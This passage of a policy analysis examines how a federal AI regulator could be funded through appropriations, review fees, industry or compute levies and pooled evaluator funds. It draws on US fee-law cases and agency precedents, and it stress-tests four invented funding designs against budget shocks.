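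A bigger budget can protect a regulator. An agency that can't afford to run its own tests has to rely on the developer's account of what a model can do, and a levy might pay for enough engineers and computing power to check it. In 2007 an examiner at the Office of Thrift Supervision wanted to lower Washington Mutual's compliance rating but decided not to fight the bank over it because, she told her superior, "we don't have the resources to show the risk".

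## Legal limits on money raised outside the annual budget

A federal AI regulator that wants to pay engineers with developers' money needs permission from Congress both to charge the developers and to spend what it collects. An agency can easily have permission to charge fees without permission to spend them.

### What an agency can charge without a new law

Most federal agencies have a general power to charge fees under the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952. Under the Act, government services, licenses and other things of value should pay for themselves as far as possible. Each agency head may set a fair fee by regulation, considering the cost to the government, the value to the recipient and the public interest. The Commerce Department could therefore consider charging for CAISI's tests without new legislation.

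The Supreme Court has read this power narrowly. In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that regulating cable television cost it about $1.1 million a year. It began charging every cable system 30 cents per subscriber each year, enough to recover roughly the whole amount. A trade association challenged the charge and won at the Supreme Court in *National Cable Television Assn. v. United States* (1974).

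The Supreme Court held that a fee goes with a voluntary act, such as applying for permission to practice medicine, and pays for a benefit that other members of society don't share, while a tax doesn't have to match any benefit and can depend entirely on the payer's income or property. The Court read the 1952 Act as authorizing only fees, measured by "value to the recipient", to avoid deciding whether Congress could hand its taxing power to an agency on such loose terms. The FCC had to recalculate its charge because it couldn't simply pass on its full costs. Some of its work must have benefited the public "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure".

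On the same day, in *FPC v. New England Power Co* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected an annual charge that the Federal Power Commission had divided among electric utilities according to their wholesale business. The Court held that the 1952 Act permits a fee only if a company has applied for an agency's services or received a specific benefit. Some of these utilities had no matters before the commission that year.

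Lower courts have since made the Act more useful. According to Lietzan, an agency may recover the full cost of a specific service to an identifiable recipient even if the public benefits incidentally. It can't charge for work that serves a separate public interest, and the fee must relate to the agency's costs, not to what the service earns the recipient. CAISI would therefore have trouble defending a higher fee for one developer than for another if they differed only in revenue.

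The $3 million review fee in the earlier example would probably fail this test, because it spread the regulator's whole budget over its reviews, much as the FCC spread its costs over cable subscribers. The regulator could charge for the staff time and computing that a particular review required, but not for studying foreign models or watching for criminal misuse of old models.

Doubts about the 1952 Act also delayed drug user fees. GAO recommended in 1971 that the FDA use the Act to charge drug companies, but the FDA's parent department repeatedly questioned whether that was legal. When Congress authorized the fees in 1992, the negotiators presented them as payment for faster reviews. Lietzan calls this a fiction, because the FDA's ten-month goal is longer than the 180 days the law already allowed.

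### What Congress can authorize

A separate statute can go much further. In a law for fiscal 1986, Congress told the Transportation Department to recover the cost of its pipeline safety programs from pipeline operators. The department charged $6.41 per mile of pipeline carrying hazardous liquids. Mid-America Pipeline sued over its bill of $53,023.52, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress could delegate its taxing power only under unusually strict rules.

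The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) that the ordinary rules for delegating power apply whether a charge is a fee or a tax. Congress must still make clear when it wants an agency to recover the cost of work that doesn't directly benefit the payers.

The pipeline law easily met the ordinary rules. Only operators covered by two pipeline safety acts had to pay, and the department could spend the money only on administering those acts. It had to base the fees on miles, revenue, miles multiplied by the volume carried, or a combination of these, and couldn't set them case by case. The department could collect no more than 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the work.

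A federal levy on large AI developers could follow this model closely. Congress would define the payers, list the permitted charge bases, restrict the spending and tie the total to an approved budget. It could let the agency choose between revenue and training compute as the basis for the charge. The Transportation Department chose mileage after consulting the industry's main trade associations, and kept it the next year even though about a third of commenters objected.

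A levy on compute providers fits the pipeline example less well, because pipeline operators were paying for their own regulation, while a cloud company might pay for the regulation of its customers. White House budget guidance, as Lietzan quotes it, limits "user charges" to people who receive special benefits from a program or are subject to regulation by it. Congress could strengthen compute providers' connection to the program by giving them duties of their own, such as reporting very large training runs to the regulator.

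| Charge | Under the 1952 Act | Under a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Review fee | Lawful if it reflects the cost of a specific review | Can also pay for related work, such as monitoring |
| Levy on all large developers | Unlawful, since some may receive no service that year | Lawful with clear wording and limits |
| Levy on compute providers | Unlawful unless they receive a specific service | Probably lawful, but looks more like a tax |

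The difference between a fee and a tax still matters elsewhere in the Constitution, which requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that a law creating a program and raising money to support it is not such a bill. But Lietzan notes that House leaders took a stricter view in the early 1990s, applying the rule when receipts could exceed the cost of a service or when the link between payers and beneficiaries was weak. Sponsors of a compute levy could avoid this argument by introducing the bill in the House.

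Exports raise a harder problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on them. Courts upheld a federal harbor charge as a user fee on imported and domestic cargo but struck it down as a tax on exported cargo. Exporters were charged according to the value of their goods, which did not closely match the port services they received. A levy on the value of exported AI chips could face the same objection.

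### Letting the regulator set the amount

The best federal precedent for a compute levy may be the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund and may pass the cost on to their customers. In 2024 they owed it $8.4 billion. Congress set no rate, and the FCC calculates one each quarter:

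rate = the fund's expected costs ÷ the companies' expected revenue

If the fund needs 25 percent of the companies' combined revenue for a quarter, a company that expects to earn $100 million that quarter pays $25 million. The group Consumers' Research challenged the system after the rate reached 25.2 percent in early 2022. It argued that Congress must set a numerical limit, such as a maximum amount or a fixed rate, when it lets an agency raise revenue.

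In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Universal Service Fund by six votes to three. The law requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The FCC therefore may not collect twice what the programs cost, though it can correct small errors by adjusting the next quarter's rate.

A maximum of this kind works only if the law also specifies what the money is for, because otherwise an agency could raise more by expanding its programs. The universal service law specifies who the subsidies should help and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. As technology develops, the FCC can change which services qualify, but it has to apply the same criteria.

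An AI statute should therefore be more specific about the regulator's tasks than about its budget. It could authorize charges sufficient to test models above a stated threshold, investigate reported incidents and monitor released models for listed dangers. The regulator could update the threshold under criteria in the law. A power to collect whatever was "sufficient to make AI safe" would be much more likely to be struck down. It might still survive, since the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for giving too little guidance, both in 1935. But the justices expect more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, as those of a frontier AI regulator might.

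A numerical cap can still leave an agency with almost unlimited discretion. The majority imagined a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, which would satisfy the challengers' test. Thomas's proposed minimum and maximum percentages for a compute levy would make the levy's size more predictable, but Congress would still need to define what the body could do with the money.

The Supreme Court also considered how much a private body may decide. A not-for-profit company owned by an association of carriers runs the Universal Service Fund and estimates the fund's costs. The majority accepted this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the rate. But in a 1936 case, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

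Under FINRA's system, a fee change can take effect before the SEC has decided whether to suspend it. The 2025 case was not about FINRA, and its reasoning doesn't show that this system is unlawful. Still, a self-regulatory organization for AI would be legally safer if its supervisor had to approve each year's budget and charges before developers owed anything, as under Thomas's July plan. Waiting for approval would slow the organization somewhat.

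### Collected money still needs an appropriation

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates from 1849, requires federal officials to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless another law provides otherwise. Fees under the 1952 Act normally go into the general fund, and the agency that collected them can't spend them without further permission from Congress.

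If CAISI charged a lawful fee of $1 million for each of 20 reviews, the Treasury would gain $20 million, but CAISI's budget would stay at $11 million. CAISI would have to pay for the reviews from that budget. Charging would leave it worse off if the fees added administrative work.

Lietzan explains that Congress can instead put receipts into an account for a particular purpose and either release the money automatically or require another vote. It can also let an agency credit fees directly to its own budget, usually without a further step. Under the pipeline law, operators paid the charges, but the Transportation Department could spend the money only as annual appropriations acts provided. An AI levy with the same wording would spare taxpayers the cost, but the regulator would still need Congress to approve its spending each year.

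### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried to keep the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau out of annual budget fights when it created the agency in 2010, after the financial crisis. The bureau, which protects borrowers and other customers of financial firms, gets its main funding from the Federal Reserve. Its director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must provide it up to a legal limit, originally set at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

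Lenders challenged the arrangement, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that it violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. The majority held that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes, and that it doesn't have to expire every year. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator standing authority to spend the money from a levy, provided the law identified the source of the money and its uses.

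The bureau's funding became much less secure soon after it won. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. In July Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, a 46 percent cut, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The same percentage cut to an AI regulator that could draw up to $100 million a year would lower its maximum to about $54 million.

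A dispute over the word "earnings" then threatened to cut off the bureau's funding. By law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that "earnings" meant profits after interest costs, not total income. The Federal Reserve had been running losses since 2022, so under this reading it had nothing to give the bureau. A federal judge rejected the reading at the end of December, and in January 2026 the bureau again requested money from the Federal Reserve.

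Congress, the bureau's own leadership and the Justice Department had all found ways to restrict the money without an annual appropriations vote. A levy on AI developers would be open to similar pressure. A hostile director could decline to send the bills, or government lawyers could adopt a narrow definition of "AI revenue". A statute could guard against both by making the levy due automatically on a fixed date and defining "AI revenue" in detail. A later Congress could still lower the rate.

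### Writing the statute

*User Fees* (2023), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), drew on Lietzan's research, which included interviews with staff at seven agencies. It focuses on the design of fee programs and sets aside constitutional limits. It advises Congress to specify how an agency sets its charges, who can get a waiver, what the agency may spend the money on, how long the money remains available, and what happens if a firm doesn't pay.

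New York's RAISE Act meets only part of this list. It identifies who pays the levy and what the money funds, but it doesn't specify what the charge is based on, and its penalty for late payment is ambiguous. The constitutional cases concern Congress, so they don't settle what New York's legislature may leave to a state agency, but the practical advice still applies.

Interest on late payments could matter a good deal with so few payers. A developer that withheld $40 million during a two-year lawsuit and earned 5 percent a year on it would gain about $4 million from the delay. ACUS recommends that Congress specify any interest charge and its rate in the statute. A law could also require a developer to pay first and seek a refund later.

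Agencies should normally set charges through a public rulemaking, and ACUS encourages them to involve the public earlier, while they are still forecasting costs and demand. An AI regulator would therefore publish its expected budget, the levy formula and the reasons for the chosen base before sending any bills. The EU's courts required a more formal process for adopting the user-counting method behind its platform fees. Publication could also help outsiders find mistakes like the FDA's miscount of drug applications. The regulator could publish total computing figures without revealing each developer's, though with only five payers it would have to make sure rivals couldn't work out the individual figures.

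ACUS also recommends regular reviews of whether fees are at the right level, whether they still serve their purpose, and whether they distort the agency's decisions or the payers' behavior. An AI regulator might find, for example, that a charge on training compute had encouraged developers to train abroad. A review could recommend charging on a different basis while the old charge continued.

Congress should also decide whether the authority to charge expires. An expiration date forces legislators to reconsider the program, but developers can also use the deadline to bargain, as drug companies do every five years. As a compromise, Congress could require a public review every five years and keep the existing levy in force until it changed the levy.

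## Combining sources and testing them against shocks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, gets its money from three sources. It expects $188.2 million of its $971.5 million budget for fiscal 2026 to come from fees for particular services and $630.6 million from annual fees on license holders, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Taxpayers cover most of the rest, because the law excludes $152.6 million of the budget from fee recovery.

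The agency must first charge for services, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. It then divides the remaining costs among license holders. The fees exclude some work, including general homeland security and preparation for regulating new types of reactors.

### Matching each task to a payer

GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) allows for splitting costs between direct beneficiaries and taxpayers. For an AI regulator, public money is the natural way to fund safety standards, research and enforcement, since developers have an interest in weak standards and few penalties.

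A levy suits standing supervision, such as permanent staff and monitoring, and review fees can cover the added cost of each submission. Those fees should probably exclude overhead, because otherwise applicants can pay more per hour when the regulator loses staff. The NRC's hourly rate includes overhead, and it rose from $318 to $337 in 2026 mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on its mission.

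Separating the money too finely also causes problems. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) describes a port where, on every shift, one customs officer did nothing but track how colleagues spent their time, because different fees could pay for different inspections. Another customs fee could pay only for a fixed list of activities, so it did not cover the security screening that officers added after September 11, 2001. An AI regulator could easily face the same problem if a new danger required work that its fees were not allowed to fund. Three broad spending categories would be easier to manage than a dozen narrow ones.

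### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter separation, with different organizations and separate funding for three functions: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building testing tools that every evaluator could use, and evaluating models. AI companies would fund the tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, but could not fund the specifications. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND, would carry out the evaluations.

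The function this arrangement puts beyond the companies' control is probably the cheapest of the three, so neutral funders could realistically afford it. But testing tools affect the results too. A specification might require a model to refuse dangerous questions about biology, while the tool determines which questions testers ask and how they score an evasive answer. Developers that paid for the tool could make the test easier without changing the specification. Neutral funders should therefore also pay someone to check the tools.

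The plan to tie multiyear funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, is a sensible protection while participation is voluntary. It is still weaker than a legal duty, because agreements end and the developer can refuse to renew them.

### A pooled fund for private evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to pay licensed private evaluators without letting developers hire them. Companies would have to pay into a common fund in advance. A separate administrator would run the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

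Each company would be placed in a fee band based on how much evaluation work it was likely to need. The bands would take account of its model families, major changes to them, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. The paper gives no rates, but suppose two developers count as one unit of work each, two count as two units each, and one counts as four, for a total of ten units. A $20 million fund would then charge $2 million a unit, and bills would range from $2 million to $8 million. A developer near the top of a band would have some reason to postpone a major change, since moving up a band could double its bill.

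Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would check their competence and security before comparing prices, and the administrator would assign the work. A developer could object if an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, and the evaluator would earn the same whether it found many failures or none. The ban on developers choosing their evaluators has the best evidence, since the Gujarat trial also assigned its auditors.

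The fund would have five accounts: core evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. None of the accounts is clearly meant for the bodies that write standards, so the plan is compatible with the rule against industry money for specifications, but those bodies would need another source of funding. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory fund would be very good for their field, which is a reason to examine the size of the fees closely but doesn't weaken the case for assigning evaluators.

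The paper also discusses a voluntary alternative, Meta's funding of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. The trust only postponed the board's dependence on Meta, however, because the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

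In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework that would also pool evaluators' fees, but only once a market for private evaluators exists. At first, the government would examine every covered developer itself. Financing is least clear for this stage, because the framework gives the government "dedicated funding and hiring authority" but names no source for the funding.

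Private evaluators would later take over some examinations. In the final phase, each developer would choose one evaluator for each of five areas of risk, and the government would assign a second. With five developers, there would be 50 examinations per cycle. The fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, but an evaluator would know which developer had chosen it and might hope to be chosen again. The second evaluator is the main protection against this, because ARI wants a review whenever the two results differ markedly.

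The framework would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that could come from any one developer, at a level that depends on the size of the market. The cap can't be very low when there are few developers. An evaluator whose only clients were five developers would get at least 20 percent of its revenue from one of them, so a 15 percent cap would force it to find other clients.

### One regulator, four designs

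The following comparison uses an invented regulator that spends $100 million a year, made up of $80 million in standing costs and $1 million for each of the 20 models it reviews. Its payers are the five firms from the earlier levy example, and any levy is split according to their training compute. Firm B therefore pays 40 percent of any levy, and it submits 8 of the 20 models.

| Design ($ million) | Public money | Levy | Review fees |
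|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Review fees only | 0 | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Levy only | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mix | 30 | 50 | 20 × 1 = 20 |

When the three sources are combined, public money pays for standards, research and enforcement, the industry levy pays for ongoing supervision, and review fees match the costs that reviews add.

Each shock in the next table happens alone and lasts no more than a year. The regulator starts without a reserve and can't change its charges until the following year. The law lets it collect and spend fees and levies without an annual appropriation. Except in the first row, each cell shows income minus costs, in millions of dollars.

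| Shock | Budget only | Review fees only | Levy only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week funding lapse | 100 × 6/52 = 11.5 short | No gap | No gap | 30 × 6/52 = 3.5 short |
| Submissions halve to 10 | 100 − 90 = 10 over | 50 − 90 = 40 short | 100 − 90 = 10 over | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| Firm B leaves | 100 − 92 = 8 over | 60 − 92 = 32 short | 60 − 92 = 32 short | 72 − 92 = 20 short |
| Submissions double to 40 | 100 − 120 = 20 short | 200 − 120 = 80 over | 100 − 120 = 20 short | 120 − 120 = 0 |

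The mix does well when submissions change, but its worst shortfall, $20 million, is no smaller than that of the budget alone. This is partly because the table leaves out the most familiar danger to a public budget, a cut by Congress. If Congress halved the public money, the budget-only design would lose $50 million and the mix would lose $15 million.

#### Which assumptions matter most

The results for the funding lapse depend almost entirely on whether the law requires Congress to appropriate the fees and levies each year. If it does, all four designs would be $11.5 million short during the lapse. Congress often provides the money afterward, so the damage is mostly six weeks of lost work.

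The two zeros in the mix depend on the fee equaling the true cost of an extra review. During a surge, the regulator might need contractors at short notice. If that raised the cost of each of the 20 extra reviews to $1.5 million, the mix would be $10 million short, while the budget and the levy would each be $30 million short.

The shortfall from losing the largest payer depends on how unequal the firms are. If all five paid the same levy and submitted four models each, losing one would leave the levy-only design $16 million short and the mix $10 million short. The shortfall also depends on whether the firm leaves or only stops paying. If B stopped paying the levy during a lawsuit but kept submitting models, the regulator's costs would not fall, and the levy-only design would be $40 million short.

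In the year after B left, the regulator could charge the other firms more. Firm A's levy would rise from $30 million to $46 million under the levy-only design, and from $15 million to $25 million under the mix. Either increase is large enough to start a political fight over the regulator's budget.

A regulator also needs more than money when submissions double. Under the review-fee design, it collects $80 million more than it needs, but it can't hire 20 reviews' worth of specialists in a few weeks. Even with much more notice, the FDA filled fewer than a third of its planned new fee-funded positions in 2025.

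#### A real fall in applications

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) came close to the second shock in 2020. Fees supplied 97 percent of its budget, and when the pandemic began, the agency forecast a 61 percent fall in applications and a loss of more than $1.3 billion in revenue by the end of the fiscal year, about a third of what it had expected to collect all year. It nearly ran out of carried-over money and sent furlough notices to almost 70 percent of its staff, its deputy director told Congress (Edlow (2020), in *Oversight of U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*).

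The pandemic explains only part of this. The agency had already forecast a $1.26 billion shortfall in November 2019, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Impending USCIS Furloughs Will Contribute to a Historic Drop in U.S. Immigration*, and critics blamed its management of its reserves and its shift of staff into enforcement. Revenue also recovered faster than the agency had expected. By July 10 it reportedly had a $121 million surplus, according to the National Law Review's *USCIS Postpones Furloughs* (2020), and it postponed the furloughs.

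Even so, a fall in paid applications also threatened USCIS's asylum and refugee work, which brought in no money and was paid for by fees from other applications. If an AI regulator were funded only by review fees, a fall in reviews would threaten its incident investigations in the same way.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

A *reserve* prevents layoffs when income falls temporarily. GAO points out that it matters most when costs don't fall with fees. After the 2009 recession reduced patent filings, the Patent and Trademark Office decided to build a reserve of three months' spending. A three-month reserve for the invented regulator would be $25 million. That would cover any one of the mix's four results, but not the $40 million gap under review fees or the $32 million gap under the levy. Building it over five years would cost payers an extra $5 million a year.

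A small reserve doesn't last long. During the partial government shutdown in January 2019, the FDA had about a month of fee money left (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Has About One Month of User Fee Funds Left, Gottlieb Warns*). A large reserve may lead payers to demand lower charges, so the regulator needs to explain it. *Principles guiding the setting and administration of fees and levies*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, recommends recording surpluses and deficits and reporting them regularly to payers.

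*Multiyear spending authority* lets a regulator carry money past the end of the fiscal year instead of rushing to spend it or losing it. It also keeps staff at work when appropriations lapse. According to Hogan Lovells' *What an FY 2026 federal government shutdown will mean for FDA*, the agency expected to keep 86 percent of its staff working during the October 2025 shutdown and could pay most of those employees from carried-over fees and similar funds.

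The Pharma Letter's *Non-fee FDA submissions update* (2025) reported that the bar on new applications that required a fee did not apply to small companies with a fee waiver. An AI law could avoid such a bar by letting the regulator collect and spend fees during a funding lapse.

When work surges, a regulator also needs authority to spend the fees it collects. Congress sometimes withheld part of the Patent Office's fees, even though each fee came with an application that someone had to examine. Officials told GAO that this was one reason they could not hire enough examiners. By 2012 the backlog was more than 640,000 applications.

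A floor and ceiling on a levy, like those in Thomas's plan for compute providers, protect the regulator from hostile officials and the payers from runaway budgets. A ceiling on total income could do harm, though. A regulator funded by the mix needs $120 million when submissions double, so a $110 million limit would leave it $10 million short. It would be safer to cap only the levy and let fee income rise with the number of reviews.

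A cap on each review fee gives developers a predictable bill. The NRC introduced fixed caps on its service fees in 2026, partly to enforce deadlines for its decisions. If an AI model needed twice the expected testing, a regulator with capped fees would have to find the extra money elsewhere or stop testing early. It should therefore be able to use its reserve for difficult cases.

Charges also need regular review. In 2007 the US immigration agency, USCIS, finished its first full fee review in nine years and raised fees by an average of 86 percent. Applications doubled in the month before the increase, which contributed to a backlog of 1.47 million. AI developers could also rush models into review before a large increase. Smaller annual changes would give them less reason to do so.

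A *public-funding floor*, like the one in PDUFA, stops Congress from using developers' money to replace its own. Without a floor, Congress could cut the mix's public share from $30 million to $10 million and raise the levy to make up the difference, increasing developers' share of the budget from 70 to 90 percent.

A *cap on any one payer's share* reduces the damage when a large firm leaves or sues. With a 25 percent cap, losing B would leave the levy-only regulator $17 million short instead of $32 million. But other firms then have to pay more. If the regulator shifted the excess to firms still below the cap, in proportion to their training compute, the bills would change like this:

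| Firm | Levy without a cap ($ million) | Levy with a 25 percent cap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 25 |
| D | 8 | 20 |
| E | 2 | 5 |

The two smallest firms would pay two and a half times as much to protect the regulator from the largest firm. Congress could instead cover the $20 million excess with public money, but the regulator would then depend more on annual appropriations.

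*Published negotiations* make it harder for payers to trade money for influence over the regulator's priorities, because the public can see the proposals and object before the regulator accepts them. The Patent Office published its plan for the reserve. In response to comments from the public and an advisory committee, it slowed the reserve's growth and lowered the proposed fees. Anyone can compare the two versions to see what the payers gained.
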